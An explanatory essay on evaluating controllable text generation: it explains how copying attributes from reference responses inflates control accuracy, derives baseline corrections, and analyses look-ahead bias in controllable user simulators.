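# Does controllable text generation hold up when the requested attribute is absent from the reference response?

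## How controllable generation works and how it is usually tested

Controllable text generation is the task of producing text that responds to an input and also has a requested property, such as an emotion, a length, a topic or a mention of a particular person. Developers want it to match a chatbot's tone to the user, fix the length of summaries and keep abuse out of a model's output. Control is hard to measure because a language model may produce the requested property without being asked, so a text that has the property does not by itself show that the request had any effect.

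*Seen to Unseen* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation that shows the problem. It comes from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English dialogues in which each utterance is labeled with an emotion and a dialogue act (what the utterance does, such as asking or informing). One speaker says that something smells good and asks what is for breakfast. The other lists scrambled eggs, soft-boiled eggs, French toast and buttermilk pancakes. The reply in the dataset is "Wow! You really went all out! Did you make any coffee?", labeled happiness and question.

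Suppose a researcher asks a model to continue this conversation with a happy question and then, from the same point, with a disgusted statement. The first request matches what the human wrote, and a model that had seen only the menu, with no request, might well have produced something cheerful anyway. Success on it is therefore weak evidence that the model follows requests. The second request runs against the conversation, though sensible replies exist, such as saying that some people cannot stand the smell of eggs. Success on this request is stronger evidence because the model is less likely to produce such a reply unprompted.

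The context is the input the model responds to, here the talk about breakfast. A control attribute is a property the output should have. The reference response is the human-written output that the dataset pairs with the context. *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2023) groups related attributes into aspects, such as emotion, which includes happiness and disgust. Ordinary generation draws a response from P(response | context), while controlled generation draws it from P(response | context, a), where a is the attribute or set of attributes.

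An attribute classifier predicts which attribute a text has. It can be a neural network with millions of parameters or a single rule, such as Zhang and colleagues' rule that a reply is a question if it contains a question mark. Researchers use classifiers to label training data, guide generation and grade the results.

### Four ways of controlling the output

The simplest method is reranking, which leaves the model unchanged and chooses among its outputs. Zhang and colleagues sample five candidate replies for each context, score them with the attribute classifiers and keep the best. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, collect candidates with a wide beam search, which extends several partial texts at once, and return the one the classifier scores highest, regardless of fluency. Reranking can only select from what the model already generates.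 If a model gives a disgusted reply to the breakfast context one time in fifty, five independent samples include at least one with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. If an emotion appears in half of the model's replies, the probability is 97 percent.

A control code is a token added to the input that names the wanted attribute, and the model learns its meaning from training examples. CTRL, the language model that gave the method its name, had 55 codes and was trained from scratch. Yang and Klein (2021) note in *FUDGE* that this is expensive, and later researchers mostly fine-tune an existing model instead. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) call the procedure conditional training. They label every reply in the training set automatically, add the label to the input, and train the model to predict each word of the reply from the context, the earlier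 words and the label. For question-asking they used eleven settings, from 0 to 10, where setting 3 means that 30 percent of the replies should contain a question mark.

The method depends on the training data containing enough examples for the model to learn what the code means. See and colleagues tried to control repetition this way and failed, because the human conversations contained too few repetitive replies to learn from. When they tried to control how closely a reply relates to the partner's last remark, the model learned only a very weak connection between the code and the output.

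Weighted decoding intervenes while the text is being written. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Weighted decoding raises the probability of tokens that fit the wanted attribute:

P(token | past, a) ∝ P(token | past) × P(a | past, token)^α

Here "past" means the context and the words so far. The first factor is the ordinary language model. The second estimates how likely the text is to have attribute a if this token comes next. With α = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule without its denominator, P(a | past), which is the same for every candidate token and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Setting α to 0 turns control off, and values above 1 give the attribute more weight than Bayes' rule justifies. For that reason, Yang and Klein keep α at 1, while Zhang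 and colleagues adjust it.

Suppose the reply in the breakfast context so far is "That smells". To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the model considers only three next words, with invented probabilities.

| Next word | Model alone | P(disgust \| past, word) | Result, disgust, α = 1 | Result, disgust, α = 2 | P(happiness \| past, word) | Result, happiness, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
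| amazing | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| fine | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| awful | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

For disgust at α = 1, the products are 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014, 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. They sum to 0.084, and dividing each by that sum gives the fourth column. The probability of "awful" rises from 0.05 to 0.54, so the model still picks the wrong kind of word nearly half the time. Squaring the classifier's estimate raises the probability to 0.94. Control makes a much smaller difference for happiness, raising "amazing" from 0.70 to 0.86, because it was already the most likely word.

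The second factor is hard to compute because whether a text is disgusted or formal depends on the whole text, most of which has not been written yet. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) explain in *TRACE Back from the Future* that an exact value would require summing over every possible continuation, weighted by its probability, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Every weighted decoding method approximates that sum. Yang and Klein cut each labelled text after every token and train a classifier on the resulting beginnings, each with the label of the finished text, so that it learns to predict the finished text's attribute from its beginning. Asked to end a line of verse on a rhyme for "fear" at the tenth syllable, their system wrote "pretty" first, which left room for "clear". Director, one of the systems in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, predicts the attribute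 from the language model's internal state. Weng and colleagues replace the language model with a simpler statistical model for which the sum can be computed exactly. They argue that sampled continuations and trained classifiers both do badly on rare attributes, because the samples seldom contain one and the classifiers have few examples to learn from. They are defending their own method, but the reasoning applies to any estimate based on few examples.

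Yang and Klein also save computation by considering only the 200 tokens that the language model ranks highest at each step. This matters for unusual requests because a lower-ranked token cannot be chosen at that step, however well it fits the attribute.

Controlling several attributes at once requires several classifiers, and the usual implementation multiplies their estimates together. This assumes that the attributes are independent given the text so far, which is convenient but often false.

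Setting the control weight too high makes the text incoherent. See and colleagues used an additive form of weighted decoding to make a chatbot's replies more specific by favouring rare words. In one example, the chatbot's partner says he is studying law. With no weighting, the reply was "That sounds like a lot of fun!", and at a weight of 3 the model added a question about how long he had been studying. At 7 it produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 a string of words from several languages. The weight at which replies stopped making sense varied between examples, so no single setting was safe for all of them.

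The fourth method is to request the attribute in plain words from a model trained to follow instructions. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) gave gpt-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old, prompts such as this one: "Answer the following question expressing disgust. What is the capital of France?" This method needs no classifier and no access to the model's probabilities, but its results depend on the prompt's wording. Across the prompts they tried, a score combining precision and recall over six emotions ranged from 0.457 to 0.785, and putting delimiters around the question lowered it from 0.738 to between 0.527 and 0.700.

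Prompting has nonetheless overtaken the specialised methods. Ashok and Póczos had crowdworkers rate continuations for positive sentiment from 1 to 10. On the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, a plain request for positive text scored 8.11 and the FUDGE method 7.49. The base version of Mistral, with no request, scored 7.26, so all three scores were within one point of each other, with a stated margin of about half a point either way. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared prompts with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations. They graded concept, instruction-following and fluency separately and combined the three into one score out of 4. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 3.10, the best steering vector 2.56 and the model without any request 0.81, and the order was the same on two other models of similar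 size. Requests for several attributes together remain harder. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting, reports that such prompts often produce text that satisfies one attribute but does worse on another.

### The usual test

Testing any of the four methods requires a set of requests, and for dialogue the most convenient source is the dataset itself. Zhang and colleagues used DuLemon, a Chinese dataset of open-domain conversations that had no attribute labels. They trained one classifier for emotion, with eight classes, and one for gender style, each about 94 or 95 percent accurate. They then used the classifiers and the question-mark rule to label every human reply in the dataset, including the 2,412 in the test set.

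For each of those contexts, the researchers give the model the context and the labels of the human reply, such as happiness and question. The model writes a reply, and the classifiers that labelled the human reply then label the model's. Control accuracy is the share of outputs that the classifiers label with the requested attribute. A separate measure compares the output with the reference response. Zhang and colleagues use BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, and Zeng and colleagues use BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. High scores on both control accuracy and similarity seem to show that the model's replies follow the request and read like something a person would say in that context.

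This procedure is a reference-attribute test, because it requests the attribute that the reference response has. The context helped to bring about that attribute, so a model can score well by writing what it would have written without the request. A swapped-attribute test keeps the context but requests other attributes, including ones the reference lacks. Similarity to the reference is then no longer a useful measure, because a disgusted reply should not resemble a delighted one. In either test, researchers can get an uncontrolled baseline by running the same model without the request and scoring its outputs against that request.

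Unlike work on dialogue, work on free text often has no reference responses. Researchers take a set of openings and ask the system to continue each one with every attribute value. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) reran twelve systems this way on four sets of openings, from 35 short generic phrases to 5,000 neutral sentence beginnings from the web. It graded each attribute with three classifiers and averaged the results. Averaging is useful because scores can vary by classifier. GeDi, for example, scored 95.0, 97.6 and 81.0 percent on sentiment. Most systems did worse than their developers had reported.

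This design pairs each opening with every value once, so a system that ignored the request would score 50 percent on two sentiments, 25 percent on four topics and 12.5 percent on the eight pairs of sentiment and topic. Multi CTG scored 50.1, 24.9 and 12.5 percent when asked for the pairs, and DExperts scored 50.4 percent on sentiment, which is about what each would score with no control at all. However, *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists DExperts at 94 percent when the request is for positive text from neutral openings, so its low score here is at least as likely to come from a fault in the rerun as from a method that never worked.

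Openings can also reveal the requested trait. Xu and colleagues used a language model to write their benchmark's questions for each target trait. Because the wording of such questions tends to elicit the trait, they rewrote each question to point towards a related but different one.

### Three senses of "out of distribution"

Researchers who suspect that a test is too easy often add an "out of distribution" test, in which the test cases differ from the model's training data. The phrase has at least three meanings. Zhang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues, for example, use it for different tests in papers from the same year on controlling the emotion of dialogue replies.

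Zhang and colleagues test an attribute that is unlikely for the context. The model has learned from examples of disgust and of conversations about breakfast, but the two seldom occur together. Sahler and Jentzsch show how uneven a model's default emotions can be. Without any emotional instruction, 55 of gpt-3.5-turbo's 80 answers were neutral, 23 joyful, one angry and one fearful. None expressed sadness, surprise or disgust, which were three of the six emotions they later requested.

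"Unlikely" can mean unlikely for a person to write or unlikely for the model to generate, and an attribute can be one without the other. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the first line of each of the 154 couplets that close Shakespeare's sonnets and asked for a second line in metre and rhyme. A human poet would normally supply one. A strict rule-based checker, which passed only 45 percent of Shakespeare's own lines, passed none of the lines from GPT-2 alone and 44 percent of those generated with FUDGE. The request was therefore hard for the uncontrolled model even though it matched the reference response.

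Zeng and colleagues tested unseen combinations, meaning attribute values that each occur in training but never together. DailyDialog has six emotions and four acts, which makes 24 pairs. The researchers trained on 18 pairs and tested on the other six. The labels still came from the human replies, so each request suited its context even though the pairing was new.

The third possibility is that the context is new. Ashok and Póczos point out that researchers routinely train sentiment classifiers on film reviews and then use them to steer or judge text that continues news or chat. The attribute may be ordinary and the request easy, but the text is unlike the classifier's training data.

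A test can be new in one of these ways and unremarkable in the others.

| Test | Attribute unlikely for the context | Combination absent from training | New kind of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: labels copied from the reference | no | no | no |
| Zhang and colleagues: all eight emotions for each context | mostly yes | not by design | no |
| Zeng and colleagues: held-out pairs of emotion and act | no | yes | no |
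| Han and colleagues: positive text from neutral openings | no | no | yes |
| Han and colleagues: positive text from negative openings | yes | no | yes |

The last two rows can be compared because they differ only in the first column. In both, Han and colleagues trained on sentences from film reviews and tested on openings from web pages. GPT-2 without control continued half of the neutral openings positively and none of the negative ones. The largest version of DExperts produced positive text from 94 percent of neutral openings and 36 percent of negative ones. For the largest version of Han and colleagues' own method, the figures were 91 and 41 percent. Every method they compared produced positive text less often from negative openings than from neutral ones.

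## Why attributes copied from the reference raise the score

Zhang and colleagues ran their second test, which requested all eight emotions, because a model may match by coincidence the attributes copied from the reference. Elementary probability shows what the rate of coincidental matches depends on, and why requesting every attribute reduces it to a known level.

### The score of a model that never sees the request

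Consider one aspect, such as emotion, with K possible values, and a classifier that gives every text exactly one of them. Let p(a|c) be the share of human replies to context c that have attribute a, and q(a|c) the same share for the uncontrolled model. In a reference-attribute test, the request is in effect a random draw from p. The uncontrolled model does not see it, so its output is a separate draw from q, and both draws give attribute a with probability p(a|c) × q(a|c). Adding over the attributes and averaging over the contexts gives the uncontrolled baseline, b:

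b = average over c of Σₐ p(a|c) q(a|c)

Suppose people answer the breakfast remark happily 70 percent of the time and with each of three other emotions 10 percent of the time. A model that replies with the same frequencies scores 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. A model that always answers happily scores 0.70, although its replies vary less than people's. Decoding methods that pick the most probable text can therefore have a higher baseline than random sampling from the same model.

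In a swapped-attribute test that requests all K attributes for every context, each attribute makes up 1/K of the requests, so 1/K replaces p(a|c). The shares q(a|c) add up to one, so the baseline is 1/K. A deterministic model that ignores the request scores exactly 1/K on every context, because it writes the same reply each time and that reply's label matches one of the K requests. This holds even if the classifier mislabels the reply, since a wrong label also matches exactly one request. With Zhang and colleagues' eight emotions, a model that ignores the request scores 12.5 percent, whereas their uncontrolled model matched 46 percent of the emotions copied from the references.

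The difference between the two baselines is:

b − 1/K = average over c of Σₐ (p(a|c) − 1/K)(q(a|c) − 1/K)

It is zero if either people or the model uses all the attributes equally often in every context. It is positive when the model favours the attributes that people favour, as training on human text encourages it to do. It can also be negative, as with the Shakespeare couplets, where the human poet always rhymed and GPT-2 alone never passed the check.

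The 1/K result holds only if every text has exactly one label. In *The Illusion of Control* (2026), for example, a language model judged generated restaurant reviews on sentiment, cuisine and tense, which had two, five and two possible values. Random guessing would therefore satisfy 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.2 of the three requests on average. One method's texts satisfied only 0.80, because many were too garbled to express any attribute.

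### A model that obeys some of the time

Most controlled models fall somewhere between ignoring every request and satisfying every one. The simplest description is that the model obeys a request with probability L and otherwise writes what it would have written by default. It succeeds whenever it obeys, and also when it does not obey but its default happens to match:

accuracy = L + (1 − L)b

Take an invented case with four emotions, in which the model's default emotion matches the reference for 70 percent of contexts.

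| Share of requests obeyed | Reference-attribute test | Swapped-attribute test, all four emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 25% |
| 50% | 85% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 97% | 92.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A system that obeys half the time scores 15 points higher than one that never obeys in the first test, and 37.5 points higher in the second. The reference-attribute test is therefore worse at telling systems apart. With 100 independent requests, a score of 85 percent has a standard error of 3.6 points, which gives an uncertainty of 12 points in L. For the score of 62.5 percent, the uncertainty in L is 6.5 points. The gap between the tests shrinks as L rises, so the choice of test matters least for systems that obey nearly every request.

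Some researchers request only the attributes that the reference lacks. In the invented case, this leaves three emotions to request in each context. The default response satisfies one of the three requests in 30 percent of contexts and none in the rest, so a model that ignores requests scores 10 percent instead of 25. Scores from the two designs are not comparable without their baselines.

In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) trained BART, a model that turns one text into another, to write news headlines with a control code for "short" or "long". They then requested both lengths for every test article. The model produced the right length 89.6 percent of the time when the code matched the original headline and 64.1 percent when it did not. If the model obeys a share L of requests and otherwise writes its default length, the two accuracies add up to 1 + L, because the default always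 satisfies one of the two requests. L is therefore 0.54, and the default matches the original headline 78 percent of the time. A score of almost 90 percent on matched requests can come from a model that obeys only about half of them.

Two equations can always fit two unknowns, so the fit alone is not evidence for the obey-or-default model. The one outside check comes from a separate classifier, which predicted headline length from the article alone with 73 percent accuracy, close to the 78 percent that the fit requires.

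The 85 percent score is a poor measure of the control method, because the same model would reach 70 percent without any control. It could still be a fair forecast of how often replies will have the chosen emotion, if requests in actual use also tend to suit the context. Zhang and colleagues assume that a separate component of the chatbot chooses the attributes, and a sensible component would seldom choose disgust at a plate of pancakes.

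### Correcting for the baseline

Solving the equation for L gives baseline-corrected control, where A is the control accuracy:

L = (A − b) / (1 − b)

This is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the request achieved. It is 0 for a model that ignores requests, 1 for a model that satisfies all of them, and negative if the request makes the wanted attribute rarer. In the invented case, both tests give 0.5, from (0.85 − 0.70) / 0.30 and (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, removes chance agreement in the same way.

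The correction can change which of two results looks better. In *Summarization with Precise Length Control*, Miculicich, Xie and colleagues (2023) requested summaries with the same number of sentences as the reference. An older method, which groups lengths into a few ranges and uses the range as the control code, scored 87.1 percent on news articles and 77.5 percent on scientific papers. A summarizer given no length request matched the reference's sentence count 60.1 percent of the time on news but only 20.3 percent on papers. If that is the right baseline for the older method, its corrected control is 0.68 on news and 0.72 on papers, and its higher raw score on news came from the higher baseline.

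The formula recovers L only if the chance of obeying does not depend on the request. Perception researchers have argued about the equivalent assumption for decades. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of human vision, uses the same formula to correct for guessing and notes that it is usually justified by treating guessing as an independent process. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, contrasts this approach with signal detection theory, which attributes an observer's bias to where the observer sets a response criterion, not to random guessing.

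A control method may also raise the odds of the requested attribute without guaranteeing it. Suppose a method multiplies the odds of the requested emotion by 9, whichever emotion it is, which is roughly how weighted decoding adjusts probabilities. If the uncontrolled model gives the reference's emotion a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three 0.1, a request for the reference's emotion succeeds 95 percent of the time and a request for any other succeeds 50 percent of the time. Baseline-corrected control is then 0.85 in the reference-attribute test and 0.48 in the swapped-attribute test, although the method multiplies the odds by the same amount in both. Subtracting a baseline from a reference-attribute score therefore cannot replace swapping the requests.

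Direct evidence that models follow some requests more closely than others is hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a statement of principle in the prompt shifts a model's yes-or-no answers about its own personality and views. On average, one statement moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers by 0.22 of the full range towards a trait and by 0.56 away from it. But the paper's index divides each shift by the full range, not by the room available in that direction from the baseline. If the model started at 0.7, for instance, those shifts would cover 73 and 80 percent of the available room, and most of the asymmetry would disappear.

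A good model should also resist some requests. Chai and colleagues generated sentences for the summary reviews that conference organisers write about submitted papers. One category of sentence describes the authors' rebuttal, and they warn that it may not apply to every review and that forcing the model to write it can produce something untrue. Zhang and colleagues left gender style and question-asking unchanged when they swapped emotions, because the context sometimes determines them.

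### Common attributes and leaked answers

The baseline b has two parts. The first is the score the model would get if someone shuffled its outputs among the contexts, Σₐ p̄(a) q̄(a), where bars denote averages over all contexts. The second is the extra agreement from fitting each output to its own context. The first part can be large when one attribute is common. About 64 percent of the headlines in Chai and colleagues' data are long, so a system that always wrote long headlines would match 64 percent of them without reading an article. Their classifier reached 73 percent, only nine points more. News summaries cluster around four sentences, which helps explain why the uncontrolled summarizer matched the reference much more often on news than on scientific papers.

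Imbalance also distorts the score of a model that does respond to requests. If 80 percent of requests are for neutral replies, and a model satisfies 95 percent of those but only 40 percent of requests for each of three other emotions, its overall accuracy is 84 percent. Giving the four emotions equal weight lowers this to 54 percent. Subtracting a single overall baseline does not fix this, because the model satisfies some kinds of request more often than others.

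Datasets can be lopsided enough for this to matter. Zhang and colleagues call the emotions in their test set "extremely skewed", and the sample of 100 contexts they tried to balance for human raters still had only five each for anger, surprise and fear. Chai and colleagues' training set of review sentences had 1,491 examples that describe a weakness and 24 that record an organiser's disagreement with the reviewers. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) criticise benchmarks built from past chats and web text for the same imbalance. They note that users often want a text to be more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter. They propose sampling the possible goals uniformly so that both requests count equally.

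A copied attribute can also raise the second score in the usual test, similarity to the reference, because it reveals part of the reference to the model. In *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (2021), the model receives a sentence and the grammatical structure of its reference paraphrase, and BLEU then measures how closely the output resembles that paraphrase. The controlled model therefore doesn't have to choose among many acceptable structures, as an uncontrolled model does. *Action Controlled Paraphrasing* (2024) acknowledges that, in its own results, the control labels also guide the model towards the paraphrases in the test set.

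Even the reference's length is a useful hint. *LenAtten* (2021) explains that a summarizer given a target length may prefer candidate summaries of about that length, which brings its output closer to the reference. According to Miculicich and colleagues, all the earlier length-control methods they compared used the reference's length when reporting similarity. Their own model scored slightly lower when it had to predict the length itself. Some labels reveal far more, such as dialogue dataset labels that encode what the other speaker did later in the conversation.

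A gain in similarity suggests that the model used the label, but it is not evidence that the model would have produced a different attribute on request. Part of the gain may come from what the label reveals about the reference's content. For example, given the label "disgusted" for the reply in the breakfast scene, a model can predict that the reply mentions a smell.

A detailed label tends to reveal more about the reference than a label with two values, and an uncontrolled system is less likely to match it by chance. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), an uncontrolled system that paraphrased by translating a sentence into another language and back matched the top levels of the reference's grammatical structure only 11.1 percent of the time. Control accuracy on that task therefore needs little correction for chance matches, but comparisons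 of similarity to the reference are especially unfair to the uncontrolled system.

### What a model learns from matched pairs

Matched requests are a problem in training as well as in testing. In training examples, the context often predicts the control code, so the model can produce the right attribute without relying much on the code.

If the code is a label computed from the response, giving it to the model can lower the average training loss per response by at most the entropy of the attribute given the context, which is the uncertainty that remains once the context is known. For an attribute with two values, this limit is 1 bit when they are equally likely, 0.47 bits when the context makes one 90 percent likely, and 0.08 bits at 99 percent. The training data contain hardly any disgusted replies to cheerful menus, so a model that infers the emotion from the menu has almost the same loss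 as one that reads it from the code. The two models differ only when someone requests such a reply.

Hu and Li (2022) describe a related failure in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*. It occurs in a different kind of model, which compresses each training text into a vector and learns to rebuild the text from that vector and the attribute. Because the text already contains the attribute, the vector can carry it, and the model can learn to ignore the separate attribute input. Hu and Li also distinguish conditioning on an attribute, which keeps the circumstances that normally accompany it, from intervening, which sets the attribute independently of them. A reference-attribute test conditions on the attribute, whereas a swapped-attribute test intervenes, because the researcher assigns requests without regard to the context.

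Chai and colleagues tried two ways to break the link between context and control code. First, they resampled the training data so that headlines of an unexpected length for their article appeared more often. Second, in a method they named FAST, they had a preliminary model write a headline of the other length for every article, discarded those that came out the wrong length, and retrained on the enlarged dataset. A classifier could originally predict the headline's length from the article for 80 percent of the training examples. This fell to 52 percent after resampling, close to chance, and to 59 percent with FAST. On a test set with equal numbers of long and short headlines, control accuracy was 78.0 percent for the ordinary control-code model, 79.0 percent after resampling, and 82.5 percent with FAST.

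Removing nearly all of the correlation between article and length gained only one point, so that correlation is probably not the whole reason the model disobeyed. Resampling also has a drawback, because it repeats some examples and drops others. In a smaller experiment without repeats, the gain was 2.3 points. FAST did better, but it also added new training examples. Without the step that discards failures, its accuracy fell to 73 percent, below that of the ordinary model.

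This algebra doesn't give the size of the inflation in a real system, which depends on the model's defaults and on how often it obeys. Both can vary widely. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models reading-comprehension questions and told them to choose a wrong answer. On the questions each model had answered correctly under the normal instruction, the 0.8-billion-parameter model still chose the right answer 95.72 percent of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter model did so 4.15 percent of the time. L, as used above, is therefore about 0.04 for the small model and 0.96 for the large one. Larger models did not obey more often on every task, however. On one set of arithmetic problems, where the models had to return double the answer, the largest model ignored the instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter model.

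## Control labels read from finished conversations

A label on a whole conversation, unlike a happiness label on a single reply, describes one person's words and, at least indirectly, what the other speaker did. Such labels are common in user simulation, where a language model plays a customer or chatbot user so that developers can test an agent (the system that answers the user) without recruiting people. Developers often use a label to request a particular kind of user, such as someone who grows frustrated while booking a flight.

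*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train such a simulator. Developers collect conversations between real users and an existing agent. An annotator, usually a language model, reads each finished conversation and labels it. The developers then train the simulator to predict each user message from the label and the conversation up to that point. To test a new agent, they give the simulator a label and run a conversation between it and the agent.

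Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Know You First and Be You Better*, trained a simulator this way on about 88,000 conversations between people and chatbots. A language model read each conversation and wrote a profile of the user, including personality, goals and task details, and the simulator learned to reconstruct the user's side from that profile. If a chatbot's suggestion gave the user a new goal halfway through, the profile could include that goal as though the user had started with it.

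### What the label contains

Suppose the old agent gave unhelpful answers, some users became angry, and the annotator labelled them "easily frustrated". The agent partly caused this label, even though it looks like a description of the user. The simulator learns to write angry messages for users with this label, and will do so even when a new agent answers perfectly. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, because each simulated message depends on information about later events in the conversation.

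The bias follows from Bayes' rule. With unlimited data, a simulator trained on such labels follows the weighted decoding formula with α = 1, applied to whole messages instead of tokens. The second factor, here P(label | past, message), is the probability that the finished text will have the label. In ordinary generation the model writes the rest of that text, but in a conversation the agent writes part of it, so this probability averages over what the agent in the training conversations would have said next. The simulator keeps using that average when a different agent is answering.

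Theorem 1 in the paper gives the size of the resulting error. It applies to any label whose probability changes when the agent acts, and it assumes that evaluators request labels as often as they occurred in the old data. The simulation makes a complete conversation too common or too rare by a factor equal to the product of one ratio per turn, averaged over the labels the annotator might give the conversation. Each ratio is the label's probability just before the agent's message divided by its probability just after, with both calculated using the old agent's behaviour. The factor does not depend on the new agent's behaviour.

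The paper illustrates this with an agent that recommends one of two items. Users buy item 1 in 80 percent of cases when it is recommended, and item 0 in 20 percent. The old agent recommended each item half the time, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. The label records whether a conversation did. A new agent always recommends item 1, so its true success rate is 80 percent, but the simulated rate stays at 50 percent. Half the simulated users have the "purchase" label and always buy, because every training conversation with that label ended in a purchase. The other half never buy. The purchase label had a probability of 0.5 before the recommendation and 0.8 after it, so the theorem's factor is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Multiplying the true success rate of 0.8 by this factor gives the simulated rate of 0.5.

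An agent that always recommended item 0 would also score 50 percent, although its true rate is 20 percent, so evaluators could not use the simulator to tell the best agent from the worst. The example is extreme because the label is the outcome that the test measures, and few evaluators would knowingly choose such a label. The same mistake is smaller and harder to notice with a label such as "easily frustrated".

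A simulator with look-ahead bias makes the conversation unrealistic by following its label. This differs from a coincidental match in a single response, where the model may have ignored the request. Requesting other labels would not fix the bias. It would show that the simulator can play both satisfied and frustrated users with the same agent, when a realistic user's satisfaction should depend partly on what the agent does. Look-ahead bias does not arise when a model writes one reply to a fixed context, as in the DailyDialog tests, because nobody else acts before the reply is finished.

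Tennenholtz and colleagues compare the bias to a known fault in return-conditioned reinforcement learning. In that method, researchers train a model on recorded episodes to predict each action from the current situation and the total reward the episode went on to earn, called its return. They then ask the model for a high return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions. One always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. In their data, a third of the episodes with a return of 1 came from this gamble, so a model asked for a return of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data does not help, because the losing gambles are never among the examples with a return of 1. Paster and colleagues instead label each episode with the average return of similar behaviour, which removes the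 effect of luck.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same reweighting formula for actions. They prove that return-conditioned supervised learning comes close to the best possible policy if, among other conditions, the environment is nearly deterministic and the requested return is common enough in the data. Conversations are seldom nearly deterministic. User simulation is also harder than the gambling example because the new agent behaves differently from the recorded one.

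*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) is less critical of the method. It attributes the failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and the objective used in evaluation, and finds that conditioning on success improves a policy cautiously when the two agree. This defence does not apply to user simulators, which should reproduce users' behaviour rather than improve on it.

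### Errors that grow with the conversation

A label can also imply different things about the user when the agent changes. In another of the paper's examples, users open with request A or request B equally often. With the old agent, all conversations that open with A succeed, and half of those that open with B do. With a stricter new agent, the success rates are 50 percent for A and 10 percent for B. Given the label "success", the simulator opens with A two-thirds of the time, as in the old data. Among successful conversations with the new agent, five-sixths would actually open with A. To correct the simulation, an evaluator would have to weight each A opening by 1.25 and each B opening by 0.5. Across the simulated conversations, these weights average 1 and have a variance of 0.125.

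Every user turn adds a weight of this kind, and the weights multiply. Theorem 2 concerns the variance of the product. If the variance of the weight at every turn, given the conversation so far, is at least some η greater than zero, then after T turns the variance of the product is at least

(1 + η)^T − 1

With η = 0.125, this lower bound is 0.80 after five turns and 9.5 after twenty. When the variance is high, a few simulated conversations receive most of the weight and any corrected estimate becomes unreliable. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this controllability collapse.

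They also write that testing a new agent guarantees the condition, which is too strong. If the stricter agent had halved both success rates, to 50 and 25 percent, request A would still open two-thirds of the successful conversations and both weights would be 1. The condition holds only if the new agent changes what the label reveals about the user's messages at every turn. In the recommender example, all the weights are 1, yet the success rate is wrong by 30 points because the error is in how often each label occurs.

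### Three remedies and their costs

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three changes to training. The simplest is to use only traits that were fixed before the conversation began, such as the user's expertise. The agent cannot affect these, so the factor in Theorem 1 is 1. With this change, evaluators can still request an impatient user, but they can no longer request a conversation that ends in frustration.

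Such traits are also hard to obtain from old conversations. To test this remedy, the researchers used "cognitive profiles" that covered traits such as expertise and familiarity with AI, but their annotator inferred the profiles from whole conversations, so the agent's behaviour could still have influenced them. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) took more care with customer-service conversations. Their annotator wrote each profile from the early part of the conversation, with the outcome hidden. But it saw the full dialogue when it scored the user's intent at each turn, and those scores were also used in training.

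Step-wise control replaces the fixed label with a state that describes the user's emotion, mental effort and intention. At every turn, the simulator updates this state from the conversation so far and then writes the message. The annotator that prepares the training data also sees only the conversation up to that turn. With this method, evaluators can no longer decide where the conversation goes. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) restores some of that control by letting them specify what each user message should do, given the conversation so far.

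Researchers can also regain some control by setting a simulated user's starting mood and a rule for how that mood responds to the agent. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in 500 conversations with each of four shopping assistants. Under a "low-patience" rule, repeated misunderstandings or long-winded answers quickly reduced the simulated user's patience. Frustration then appeared in 38.6 percent of conversations with a dry, technical assistant and 9.8 percent with an empathetic one. When the researchers instead used the label "ends frustrated", the rate was between 75 and 78 percent for all four assistants, which made it almost useless for judging their quality. With a rule for average patience, the rates were within five points of those for real users. The researchers had no comparable group of real low-patience users, so nobody knows whether 38.6 percent is realistic.

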